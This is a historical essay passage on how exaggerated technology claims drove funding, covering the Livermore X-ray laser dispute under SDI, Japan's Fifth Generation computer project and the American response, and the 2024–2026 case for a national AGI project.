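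Six days after that, Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, that three measured quantities were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the programme was ready for engineering. By then, Livermore had obtained useful measurements from only two explosions. *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes the letter.

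Roy Woodruff, the associate director responsible for the programme, drafted a letter of correction. He changed Teller's phrase to "solid qualitative agreement", meaning a looser match between the test and the computer predictions. He added that many physics questions remained and that nobody had established a military use. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that Woodruff not send the letter, and Woodruff did not. Batzel later explained that Keyworth, a physicist, already knew about the programme and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist".

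Woodruff's own statements weaken part of his case. In a January 1984 memorandum to Keyworth and other officials, he described two of the same three quantities as in "excellent quantitative agreement with predictions". He disagreed with Teller more about what the results meant than about the results themselves. Teller, a theorist, thought that once a laser had worked, only engineering remained, while Woodruff thought Livermore needed more experiments before it could say whether a weapon was feasible. George Miller, who later succeeded Woodruff, told GAO that the laser had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and still was not in 1988.

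In December 1984 Teller made a much larger claim in letters to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser. He described Super-Excalibur, a proposed successor to Excalibur. Its intended brightness was secret, but later accounts put it at about a million times Excalibur's, which would multiply the range by a thousand or allow many more beams. Teller told Nitze that one module the size of an executive desk "could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force". Super-Excalibur was then mostly theory. Livermore had begun experiments on components but had not tried the concept in a nuclear test. A month before Teller wrote, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to resume arms talks that would cover space weapons.

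Woodruff also drafted a reply to Nitze, in which he called a weapon like the one Teller had described "not impossible, but very unlikely." At current funding, he wrote, Livermore would not reach even Excalibur's brightness before the end of the century. He estimated that about $150 million a year for several years might make that brightness possible, and that a complete weapon would then need several billion dollars more.

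Batzel again preferred that Woodruff not send the letter. He told GAO that he had no objection to the technical comments, but that requests for money were supposed to go through the Department of Energy and he wanted Woodruff to make his point in person. Woodruff briefed Nitze for about two hours in February 1985 but left him nothing in writing, so Nitze had Teller's claims on paper but had to rely on memory for Woodruff's objections. Woodruff did not write to McFarlane because he assumed Batzel would object. He also failed to get a meeting with William Casey, the director of the CIA, whom Wood briefed that April. Neither McFarlane nor Casey heard the objections from Woodruff. Woodruff could not ask outside physicists to judge the dispute because the numbers were secret.

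### The faulty brightness measurements

Wood's briefing to Casey included figures that Livermore had to revise within months. The experimenters measured a beam by bouncing it off beryllium reflectors and recording the light. George Maenchen, a Livermore physicist, warned in a memo that the reflectors could also glow when the explosion heated them. Without a separate calibration, nobody could tell how much of the signal came from the laser. Los Alamos physicists later did this calibration and found that oxygen in the reflectors added light, so the beam had looked brighter than it was.

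GAO's earlier report, *SDI Program* (1986), credits Livermore's own analysts with raising doubts about the data. The laboratory presented results to SDI officials in June 1985 and returned with corrected ones in July. GAO agreed with the Department of Energy that the detectors had no "design flaw" as such, but its reasons were classified, so readers outside the government could not check them.

The same report partly supports the laboratory. GAO interviewed every critic the Los Angeles Times had named and found that all of them worked on or reviewed the programme and generally supported it. None disputed that an X-ray laser had worked, although Los Alamos had found little sign of one in its own experiment in August 1984. Secret review therefore did find the error, but only after Teller and Wood had taken their optimistic account to the White House and the CIA.

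The Los Angeles Times' *Shadow Over 'Star Wars'* criticised Livermore in November 1985 for going ahead with a $30 million test even though other government scientists had warned that a key instrument was inaccurate. The GAO saw no need for a delay because Livermore had reconfigured some of the equipment. The December 28 test showed that the laser's beam was dimmer than Livermore's scientists had believed. Their efforts to focus it also failed, which mattered just as much because a beam that spreads too widely cannot destroy a distant missile, however much energy it carries.

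### The investigations

Woodruff resigned as associate director in October 1985. He later said the laboratory had forced him out and reduced him to entry-level status because of his allegations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading ‘Star Wars’ Data*. The University of California, which ran Livermore, promised in October 1987 to return him to a suitable job. By then newspapers had reported his grievance, and Congressman George Brown asked GAO to investigate.

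In its 1988 report, GAO found that Livermore's managers and programme staff, including Woodruff, had made statements similar to most of those he objected to. They had predicted Excalibur on about the same schedule as Teller, although they assumed funding that never came. Soon after Teller's December 1984 letters, they also began mentioning Super-Excalibur's brightness goal in presentations. The Livermore scientists GAO interviewed disagreed about whether the disputed statements were accurate.

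GAO's finding was narrower than it sounds, because it took the laboratory's official statements as its standard and did not try to determine whether they were correct. GAO also left Teller's most extraordinary claim, the desk-sized weapon, out of the comparison, reasoning that this was a possible use of something that existed mainly in theory. Batzel had told a House committee in 1986 that no data supported that claim, though he later added that no data refuted it either.

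Teller and the laboratory had a reasonable defence of the letters' wording. Teller had written that Super-Excalibur might be possible "in principle", with "considerable luck", and Batzel pointed out that nothing in the letters broke a law of physics. Most of the scientists who gave GAO an opinion thought that reaching Super-Excalibur's brightness within a few years was conceivable or at least not impossible, especially with strong support. Two physicists who investigated at the Department of Energy's request concluded that Teller and Wood had spoken for themselves, not for Livermore. One of the investigators, John Foster, reported that the officials who heard Teller and Wood's presentations did not feel misled. But Foster had once directed Livermore, and officials who had believed an exaggeration might well say they did not feel misled.

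Woodruff had also called the weapon "not impossible", but he judged it very unlikely. Nitze needed to know how likely it was, and Teller's letter did not include Woodruff's estimate. Teller's qualifiers make it hard to call his statements false, but they could still have left an official far too confident in the weapon when deciding what to give up in arms talks.

In *Teller's War*, the journalist William Broad judged Teller more harshly. *The Scam in the Sky* (1992), a Los Angeles Times review of the book, endorses his view that Teller repeatedly misled the White House and that wider scientific scrutiny would have exposed this sooner. Scientists from outside the laboratories did reach a more cautious view when they got access. An American Physical Society panel studied laser and particle-beam weapons for 18 months and reported in April 1987 that it would take at least another decade of research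 just to learn whether they were feasible. According to The Scientist's *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics*, the only technical challenge to the panel's report came from two SDI scientists, one of them Wood.

The argument continued after the GAO published its report. Energy Secretary John Herrington warned weapons scientists not to disagree in public, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. In 1989 Congressman Pete Stark called on the GAO to retract its report as inaccurate and biased, but the agency refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989).

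### The money and the end of the programme

The X-ray laser became Livermore's largest research effort. In the 1986 financial year the Pentagon provided $38 million for related work at the weapons laboratories, $20 million of it for Livermore's X-ray laser, and proposed to transfer another $62 million, mostly for the same purpose. The $38 million and $62 million add up to the $100 million that Teller had reportedly requested from Reagan in 1985. The government kept the full budget secret, but later accounts put its peak at $349 million in 1987. The programme also gave the laboratory a reason to oppose a ban on nuclear testing, as two of its physicists complained to members of Congress.

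The Department of Energy justified faster spending partly by the need to assess the Soviet threat. A Soviet X-ray laser could destroy American satellites, including those in a missile shield, and the department told Congress that it could assess this danger only by doing the research itself. Disappointing results did little to weaken that argument, because satellites are easier to destroy than missiles. Wood also pointed out that Soviet scientists had stopped publishing on X-ray lasers in 1977 and took this as a sign of secret work, much as Flyorov had when American papers on fission stopped appearing.

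The Soviet Union had an X-ray laser programme. In 1997 physicists from Chelyabinsk-70, a Soviet weapons laboratory, wrote that they had set out to assess the device described in the 1981 leak to *Aviation Week*, which suggests that the leak prompted at least part of the work. They reported that they had used nuclear explosions to produce X-ray laser beams in 1987. Their results make it more likely that Livermore's basic effect was real, but they are not progress towards a weapon.

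It is less clear how far Teller was responsible for SDI. According to Kirkus Reviews, Broad argues that Teller's enthusiasm won Reagan over to a programme that had cost $25 billion by 1992. However, an aide at Teller's meeting with Reagan in September 1982 thought Teller had merely confused the president. Charles Townes, who shared a Nobel Prize for the work behind the laser, gave more credit to a presentation by the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Reagan funded research on the X-ray laser but resisted putting nuclear weapons in space because he wanted to abolish them. Most of the $25 billion went to technologies other than the X-ray laser.

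By July 1988 Teller and Wood were back at the White House with a different idea, Brilliant Pebbles (Heppenheimer, 1989, *New Director Shifts Balance Of Power At Livermore Lab*). These small interceptors would destroy missiles by colliding with them, without a nuclear explosion. Even Teller had accepted the X-ray laser's limitations by July 1992. That month the Department of Energy cancelled the laser's last scheduled test under a new policy that allowed nuclear tests only to improve the safety and reliability of weapons (Los Angeles Times, 1992, *‘Star Wars’ Test Is Quietly Canceled*).

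### The Soviet response

Soviet leaders condemned Reagan's speech at once. They doubted that any shield could stop a full Soviet attack, but thought one might stop the few missiles left after an American first strike. American intelligence analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet missile defences. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* traces what happened next through the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party adviser on the defence industry.

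Soviet experts were sceptical of the technology. The Soviet Union had ended one large laser weapons project in 1978 because it did not perform well enough. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of directed-energy weapons, such as lasers and particle beams, were unlikely before about 2000. But the defence industry saw a chance to get money for its own projects. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large programmes on missile defence and space weapons, meant to provide the technology for a Soviet shield by 1995 if the country needed one. Most of the projects in these programmes already existed, and the ministries included the Mir space station and the Soviet space shuttle, probably to secure their funding.

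At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years. Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine SDI to the laboratory during that time. Reagan refused, and Gorbachev withdrew his concessions. Some accounts blame the X-ray laser for the failure to reach a deal, since it would eventually need a test in space. But Livermore officials had told GAO earlier that year that they did not envisage one, and SDI included many other systems that did need testing in space.

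Two days after the summit, the Politburo ordered proposals for faster work on countermeasures. By July 1987 Soviet engineers had a detailed set of countermeasures. Missiles could burn their fuel faster, leaving less time to hit them, or rotate so that a laser could not heat one spot for long. Another design gave the large SS-18 missile eight separate second stages, so that the defence would face many targets much earlier. Most of these measures used proven technology and cost relatively little. The Soviet Union never deployed them, since they were meant for use if arms talks failed or the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences.

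Some historians argue that SDI forced the Soviet Union to make concessions by threatening it with a technological race it could not afford. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, also thinks the programme played some part in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Gorbachev cared enough about SDI to make it a central issue at two summits. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders wanted limits on SDI mainly because they considered missile cuts impossible without such limits, and because they struggled to restrain their own defence industry.

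The timing supports Podvig's account. The Soviet Union did not significantly change its negotiating positions when it returned to the talks in 1985. It dropped its objections to SDI in 1987, after its engineers had shown that they could defeat a shield cheaply, and then signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. If fear of SDI had driven Soviet concessions, they should have come when that fear was greatest. Podvig also found no evidence that SDI or the Soviet response to it substantially increased the burden of military spending. Few of the Soviet projects were new, and most never got beyond paper research. Kataev's papers are better evidence about weapons programmes than about Gorbachev's private thinking, so SDI may still have added to his general worry about falling behind.

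Hecht suspects that Teller and Wood may have exaggerated partly to make the Soviet Union think its missiles would soon be obsolete. If so, the bluff did not fool Velikhov's commission, and it helped Soviet officials who wanted more weapons. One Soviet countermeasure, a warhead that glides through the atmosphere to avoid missile defences, flew twice in 1990. Russia tested it again in 2004 and presented it as an answer to a new American missile shield.

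## Japan's Fifth Generation computers and the American response, 1982–1993

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented a ten-year civilian plan for a "fifth generation" of computers, which would draw conclusions from stored knowledge as well as calculate. American officials heard warnings about the project, and Edward Feigenbaum, a leading American AI researcher, said the United States could lose its lead in computing. The American, British and European programmes that followed cost several times as much as the Japanese one. Japanese engineers built the machines, but the machines had almost no effect on the computer industry.

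### The Japanese plan

By the early 1980s Japan was a great industrial power, but many people there and abroad thought it relied too much on foreign science. MITI wanted Japanese researchers to do original work. It chose the name "fifth generation" to suggest creative and pioneering technology, according to IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*.

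The Japanese team chose logic programming, in which the programmer supplies facts and rules, rather than a list of steps, and the computer works out what follows from them. Suppose the facts are that Aiko is Ben's parent and Ben is Chie's parent, and the rule is that a parent's parent is a grandparent. If someone asks for Chie's grandparents, the computer finds the rule, tests the facts against it and answers "Aiko". A useful system might have thousands of rules and an enormous number of combinations of facts and rules to try. The team therefore planned machines with many processors, which would try many combinations at the same time.

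In 1982 MITI and Japanese companies set up an institute, ICOT, to run the project. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, borrowed about forty engineers and computer scientists, all under 35, from the leading computer companies for three years each. The project later employed about a hundred. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. ICOT welcomed foreign visitors and planned to share its results with researchers abroad.

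### Feigenbaum and McCorduck's warning

In 1983 Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World*. They argued that "knowledge engineering" would dominate computing by the 1990s. Knowledge engineering meant building expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, such as doctors or chemists. They also argued that the United States would be in deep trouble unless it organised a systematic effort to compete with Japan. Lehmann-Haupt (1983), reviewing the book for The New York Times, thought it went considerably further than the many books of the time that said Japanese industry was more productive than American industry.

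There was some reason for alarm, since Japan had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade. *Information Technology R&D*, a report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, states in its chapter *Foreign Information Technology Research and Development* that the United States produced about $33.6 billion worth of computers in 1982 and Japan about $7.2 billion. But Japanese production was growing almost twice as fast, and American imports of Japanese computers rose 88% in a single year. These figures were good evidence that Japanese companies could make and sell hardware, but weak evidence about whether Japanese scientists could make a computer reason.

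Feigenbaum had a professional stake in the response he urged. He led one of the main groups working on expert systems and had co-founded two companies that sold the technology, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious research for the Pentagon, had long supported his work. He told a House committee that reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing" and recommended DARPA as one of the bodies that could respond to Japan. Both companies later won DARPA contracts. But Feigenbaum knew the Japanese researchers better than most Americans did, so his opinion of them was worth considering.

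John McCarthy, another AI pioneer at Stanford University, disagreed with him in a magazine review also titled *The Fifth Generation* (McCarthy, 1984). He expected the Japanese to succeed in building parallel machines for logic programming, which he called a straightforward engineering task. He doubted that they could give the machines common sense within ten years, because this required fundamental discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on the problem, the answer was "no-one". He also objected to apocalyptic talk of a battle that only one country's computer industry could survive. Common sense was McCarthy's own field, so he too was arguing for the kind of research he did, but both of his predictions about the machines proved correct.

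### DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative

Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, trace the idea for a large American programme to Robert Kahn, head of DARPA's computing office, rather than to Japan. Kahn believed that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress, and that budget cuts in the 1970s had left good researchers short of work. He suggested a programme to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981, just as the Japanese were announcing theirs. In a written proposal a year later, Kahn asked for about $650 million to $730 million over six years and gave competition with Japan as the reason. He wrote that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on AI-based technology.

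Cooper and Kahn visited Japan and came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind in computing and AI and were taking the wrong approach. Cooper knowingly exaggerated the threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later told the historians, adding that he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for the argument. The research may still have been a good investment, since Kahn had reasons for wanting it that had nothing to do with Japan.

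Congress readily supported the program. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper had requested $50 million for the first year, but Battista recommended substantially more. Congress approved the Strategic Computing Initiative that December.

Members of Congress also wanted to know what the money would buy, so Cooper insisted on three demonstrations, one for each armed service:

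- The army would get a driverless reconnaissance vehicle that could cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour.
- The air force would get a "pilot's associate", a computer that would help a pilot with everything from navigation to tactics.
- The navy would get a battle management system that could estimate the enemy's forces, suggest attacks and simulate the results.

DARPA worked backwards from these goals to the computers it would need. The vehicle would require an expert system with about 6,500 rules, running at 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and ran at 50 to 100 a second. To see where it was going, the vehicle would also need to process at least ten billion instructions a second, while existing computers processed 30 to 40 million.

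Kahn disliked promising specific products by specific dates. The engineers building the vehicle would have to start before other researchers had made the discoveries it depended on, and nobody could predict when those would come. McCarthy had made the same objection to the Japanese timetable.

Two members of a Pentagon advisory panel, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, also doubted that AI was ready. Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's most important computer of the 1960s, feared that DARPA would waste a generation of its best young scientists. He recommended investing in powerful microcomputers, which commercial competition was already improving quickly. The group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility feared that the programme would produce "killer robots" or secretly serve Reagan's missile shield. Roland and Shiman found no evidence of a secret link to the shield,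 and Cooper himself thought the shield would not work.

### MCC, Alvey and ESPRIT

American companies also responded to the Japanese plan. Michael Dertouzos, who directed a large computer laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was alarmed by it and wrote to the heads of computer firms. Partly because of his warnings, William Norris, the chairman of Control Data Corporation, called eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in early 1982. They formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) to let competing firms fund research together. Nineteen companies had joined when it opened in September 1983, and its members invested $300 million over the next eight years. Congress helped in 1984 by cutting such ventures' potential antitrust damages by two-thirds.

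The staff of MCC's best-known project, Cyc, tried to give a computer common sense by writing down everyday knowledge as facts and rules. McCarthy had found nobody studying that problem in Japan. A decade later, the Cyc staff were still far from finished. MCC let American firms share the cost of long-term research, but it did not turn AI into a major industry.

Japan had invited Britain to join the Fifth Generation project, but a British delegation to the 1981 conference decided that Britain would do better to imitate the Japanese approach at home. *UK response to the 'fifth generation'* (Alvey, 1983) explains that the government formed the committee led by John Alvey of British Telecom in response to the Japanese programme. Hansard (1983), the record of the British Parliament, shows that the computer industry had asked for the committee because of "the increasing threat of overseas competition".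 Hansard's *computer technology committee* lists managers from ICL, GEC, Plessey, Inmos and Logica among the members. All these companies could hope to benefit from new research money.

The Alvey Programme was worth £350 million over five years, with £200 million from the government and £150 million from industry, according to Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986). The government gradually reduced funding from 1988. The programme did not save the British computer industry from foreign competition. In 1990 Fujitsu, one of Japan's largest computer companies, bought most of ICL, Britain's leading maker of large computers.

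The European Community's programme, ESPRIT, began in 1984 with about 1.5 billion European currency units for its first five years, half from public funds and half from the participants. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven traces ESPRIT to the 1981 conference, which government delegations left believing that Japan organised industrial research better than Europe did and might come to lead the world in computer products. European companies at the time had little contact with universities and almost none with researchers in other countries, but joint research became standard after ESPRIT and Alvey. Treleaven's college in London came to work more closely with Dutch, German and French companies than with any British one.

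Treleaven was a participant writing for a Japanese evaluation, so he had reason to stress the Japanese project's influence. Europeans did change how they did research, as he describes, and the change was probably useful, but the governments had hoped for a stronger position in world markets.

### What the Japanese project produced

ICOT built its parallel machines, along with a new programming language and a complete operating system for them. In June 1992 it invited foreign scientists to assess the results. Shapiro (1992), an Israeli expert on logic programming, concluded that ICOT had reached its technical goals. Its applications showed the approach was practical, but not that it was better than the alternatives. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, judged the economic impact so far to be "probably close to zero", though he thought it might eventually be enormous.

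Most of the evaluators Shapiro heard were logic programming researchers who wanted the Japanese government to keep ICOT open. He joked that the meeting was psychological warfare against the two MITI officials present. The evaluators' praise is therefore weaker evidence than their criticisms, which they had no obvious reason to invent.

The main criticism concerned the hardware. ICOT's software ran only on special machines that few people outside the project had. Several evaluators thought the hardware would matter less in the long run than the software, and some called the spending on it a mistake. Shapiro urged ICOT to adapt the software to ordinary workstations and even personal computers. Some American researchers had made a similar mistake. DARPA had bought them specialised AI computers just as others were turning to workstations.

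Developing the hardware and software took most of the ten years and left little time for applications. ICOT's own staff then wrote the applications in what Shapiro called an artificial setting, although people who needed such programs would have been better judges of their usefulness. The harder problem, which McCarthy had pointed out, was that faster inference does not help much if nobody knows how to put everyday knowledge into rules. The AI systems that eventually succeeded mostly learned from large amounts of data, though they depended on parallel processing, as the Japanese had expected.

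Foreign scientists visited the project from the start, and in 1992 MITI decided to give the software away, so secrecy cannot explain the disappointing results. The project did teach advanced computer science to hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers in Japan, according to The New York Times.

### Two verdicts on the American programme

DARPA spent just over $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993. Roland and Shiman began their history of the programme under contract to DARPA, which withdrew its support before they finished. They never got full access to the agency's records, but they were free to criticise it.

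The programme failed to meet its stated aims and did not produce machine intelligence. The army's vehicle averaged 14 kilometres an hour in its November 1987 demonstration and slowed to 8 or less to steer around plastic rubbish bins in the road. DARPA cancelled the project the following April. One officer had complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target. The pilot's associate did well in an early test, but DARPA then ordered the engineers to aim for something they could deliver quickly, and no such system had entered service by the end of the 1990s.

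DARPA never explained this failure to Congress. It published no annual reports on the programme after 1988 and moved the most successful part, parallel computing, into a new initiative for fast scientific computers. The original goal of machine intelligence disappeared, and Congress did not ask what had happened to it.

The other, more favourable verdict is based on what the programme produced. The navy got two working expert systems for planning and analysis. Research on speech recognition and language met or exceeded the goals set in 1983. DARPA also paid for a service that made computer chips from designs sent in by university researchers, so students could test their ideas on real hardware. During the 1991 Gulf War, the armed forces used logistics software called DART, which admirers say repaid everything the programme had spent on AI. That claim is hard to check, but DART was clearly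 useful.

Roland and Shiman conclude that DARPA probably spent its Strategic Computing money at least as well as most government research programmes spend theirs. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, wonders what might have happened if the money had gone to computer networks instead. Strategic Computing left networking out at first, and Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web during the same years with almost no financial support. His success shows that DARPA missed something important, but it is weaker evidence that more money would have produced the web sooner.

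Strategic Computing looks most successful as an answer to Japan, since the American lead in AI and software grew during the decade. But Cooper and Kahn had found the Japanese far behind before the programme began, so the United States might well have stayed ahead without it. American researchers gained funding either way, and at a conference in 1985 one of them called the programme a success already because "We've got the money."

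### How this differed from an arms race

Almost anyone with the right training could check the claims about Japan, unlike those about the X-ray laser, whose test results were secret. Yet the mistake in Congress went uncorrected. McCarthy published his doubts in a magazine after Congress had approved the first funding. Cooper and Kahn had reached a similar conclusion earlier, but they were asking for that funding and had no reason to ease anyone's alarm.

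The American government could also have waited a few years to see what ICOT produced, at much less risk than in 1940. Japan was an American ally and no one expected it to attack. If the Fifth Generation had succeeded, American companies might have lost sales and jobs, but they could have bought Japanese machines or studied the published research. The weapons in DARPA's plan were meant for use against the Soviet Union, but economic competition from Japan helped to justify paying for them.

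Alarmed Americans treated Japan's plan as if it were already an achievement. When Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book appeared, ICOT was about a year old and had only a few dozen researchers. Bibel thought the public had mistaken the project's long-term vision for its actual targets. Kahn had warned that Japan would outspend the United States five to one on AI, but the whole Japanese project cost less than half of what DARPA spent in response.

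## The call for a national AGI project and the money raised on it, 2024–2026

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. He argued that AGI could arrive by 2027, that superintelligence would follow and give its owner a decisive advantage, and that the US government would end up running AGI development. Washington adopted much of his language about a race with China but left frontier models to private companies, which have since raised hundreds of billions of dollars. Aschenbrenner's hedge fund grew to a reported $45 billion, then nearly collapsed in July 2026.

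### From trend lines to a government project

Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, began with two OpenAI language models, GPT-2 of 2019 and GPT-4 of 2023. He compared the first to a preschooler and the second to a smart high-school student. The computing power behind the largest models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of 3.2. Better algorithms were making each unit of computing power go further at about the same rate. If both trends continue, effective computing power after t years is

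E = E₀ × 10^(0.5t) × 10^(0.5t) = E₀ × 10^t

where E₀ is the starting level. That is a tenfold gain each year, and a ten-thousandfold gain over the four years from GPT-4 to 2027. Aschenbrenner expected a further gain from "unhobbling", which means turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out long tasks with a computer. He concluded that another jump as large as the one from preschooler to high-school student was likely by 2027.

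Developers can measure the inputs to this forecast fairly well. But the comparison with schoolchildren is a judgement, and the formula does not show what a model with ten thousand times the computing power could do. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) objected that the 2027 date depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

Aschenbrenner thought hundreds of millions of AGIs working as AI researchers could make ten years of algorithmic progress in a year or less. At half an order of magnitude a year, that adds up to five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000. But researchers need chips to run experiments, and a company's chip supply would not grow a millionfold along with its number of researchers. Aschenbrenner recognised this bottleneck and expected automated researchers to get around much of it by choosing better experiments.

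Aschenbrenner set out the military consequences in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. It opens with a 1920s passage in which Winston Churchill wondered whether a bomb "no bigger than an orange" might one day destroy a block of buildings. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to compress decades of weapons research into a few years. He compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, when American-led forces with far better technology routed a large Iraqi army. He thought a lead of a year or two might even let a country disable a rival's nuclear deterrent. This assumes that research has already become many times faster, since otherwise a year's lead would not equal decades of weapons research.

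Because so much could depend on a short lead, Aschenbrenner wanted American laboratories to guard their methods and model parameters against foreign spies. He wrote that they were handing their secrets to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". He doubted that any start-up could handle superintelligence and predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He also worried about "superalignment", the unsolved problem of reliably controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and hoped a comfortable American lead would leave time to work on it.

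Aschenbrenner, like Frisch and Peierls, wanted both speed and secrecy. They sent their memorandum privately to the British government, but he put his essays on a public website, where Chinese officials could read both his forecast and his plan to exclude them.

### How the forecasts have fared

Aschenbrenner was right about the scale of investment. He expected many trillions of dollars to go into chips, data centres and electricity before the end of the decade, and by thezvi's count Anthropic alone has committed roughly $800 billion to computing. He also expected American electricity production to grow by tens of per cent, but growth is still far short of that.

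His forecast about automated research has come partly true. Anthropic's models now contribute to the company's research and development, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, and thezvi describes automating more of this work as the company's core business plan. But people still direct the work, and no company has shown a decade of progress in a year. His date for AGI has not yet passed. Kannegieter's doubts look weaker than they did in 2024, because AI systems now solve some problems that people could not.

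Leopold Aschenbrenner's most urgent forecast is the hardest to check, because successful espionage leaves little to report. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quoted his warning that American laboratories would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China, but he had copied the files before Aschenbrenner's essay appeared. Anthropic's prospectus mentions a Chinese state-sponsored group that it caught in September 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The group was using Anthropic's coding tool to attack about 30 other targets, which is misuse of a product rather than theft of its secrets.

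There is no government AGI project so far. National security officials have become closely involved, as Aschenbrenner predicted, but mostly as difficult customers rather than partners in the cooperative national effort he had in mind. In February 2026 Anthropic publicly refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026), citing the prospectus, reports that the Pentagon also suggested that it could make Anthropic drop the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry. In August a federal court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic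 IPO Preview* (2026).

### Aschenbrenner's fund

Aschenbrenner was already planning an investment firm when the essay came out, and he discussed the plan in a podcast interview released the same day. The firm's first investors included Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe. When he spoke at Stanford University that September, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) printed the essay's summary, which mentions a "decisive economic and military advantage", above his announcement of the firm.

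The fund, also called Situational Awareness, reported $254.8 million of American holdings at the end of 2024, according to the blog post *Situational Awareness LP* (2026). *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) reported that it was managing $1.5 billion by October 2025. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the fund had since passed $20 billion and gained more than 1,000% after fees.

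Aschenbrenner's fund invested mostly in suppliers of AI companies. In early 2026 its largest holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, and it also held stakes in cloud-computing and cryptocurrency-mining firms. Fortune (2026) inferred that Aschenbrenner expected shortages of electricity and computing capacity to limit AI more than a shortage of good algorithms.

The fund was also borrowing three to four dollars for every dollar of its own capital. In July 2026 traders began to doubt that spending on AI would pay off, and the prices of some of the fund's main holdings fell by 30%. According to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026), rival traders then worked out what the fund owned and bet that it would have to sell. Its lenders demanded more collateral, so the fund sold shares, which pushed prices down further. The investment firm Citadel bought most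 of the fund's publicly traded holdings at more than 10% below market value. The fund was left with about $10 billion, including a large stake in Anthropic.

Even so, $100 invested in the fund at the start of 2026 was worth about $189 at the end of September. The fund gained 439% in the first half of the year and lost 65% in the third quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026). Aschenbrenner had started buying AI shares again by then, and the ones in his September filing fell in October. One of them, the computing company SharonAI, lost 58% that month, according to NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026).

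The fund's early gains are good evidence that Aschenbrenner foresaw the demand for chips and electricity before most investors did. They do little to support his military argument, because a company that sells generators to data centres profits whether or not AI lets one country dominate another. The July losses do not refute that argument either, since they came largely from borrowing. But he did have a financial interest in the policy he recommended, because a national project that bought electricity and computing on a huge scale would probably have raised the value of what he owned.

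### The race argument in Washington

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended funding a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It also proposed long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the government could set up such a project securely, people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before Aschenbrenner's essay brought it into the mainstream. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the Pentagon, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Critics pointed out that the commission had offered little evidence of a comparable Chinese project.

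The Trump administration asked for public comments on its AI plan in early 2025. OpenAI's March submission described "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", a phrase that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes as typical of the industry. The company wanted the federal government to shield it from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures, in return for voluntary cooperation with federal officials. It also wanted to keep training models on copyrighted work without permission. If Chinese developers could use such data and American ones could not, OpenAI wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over".

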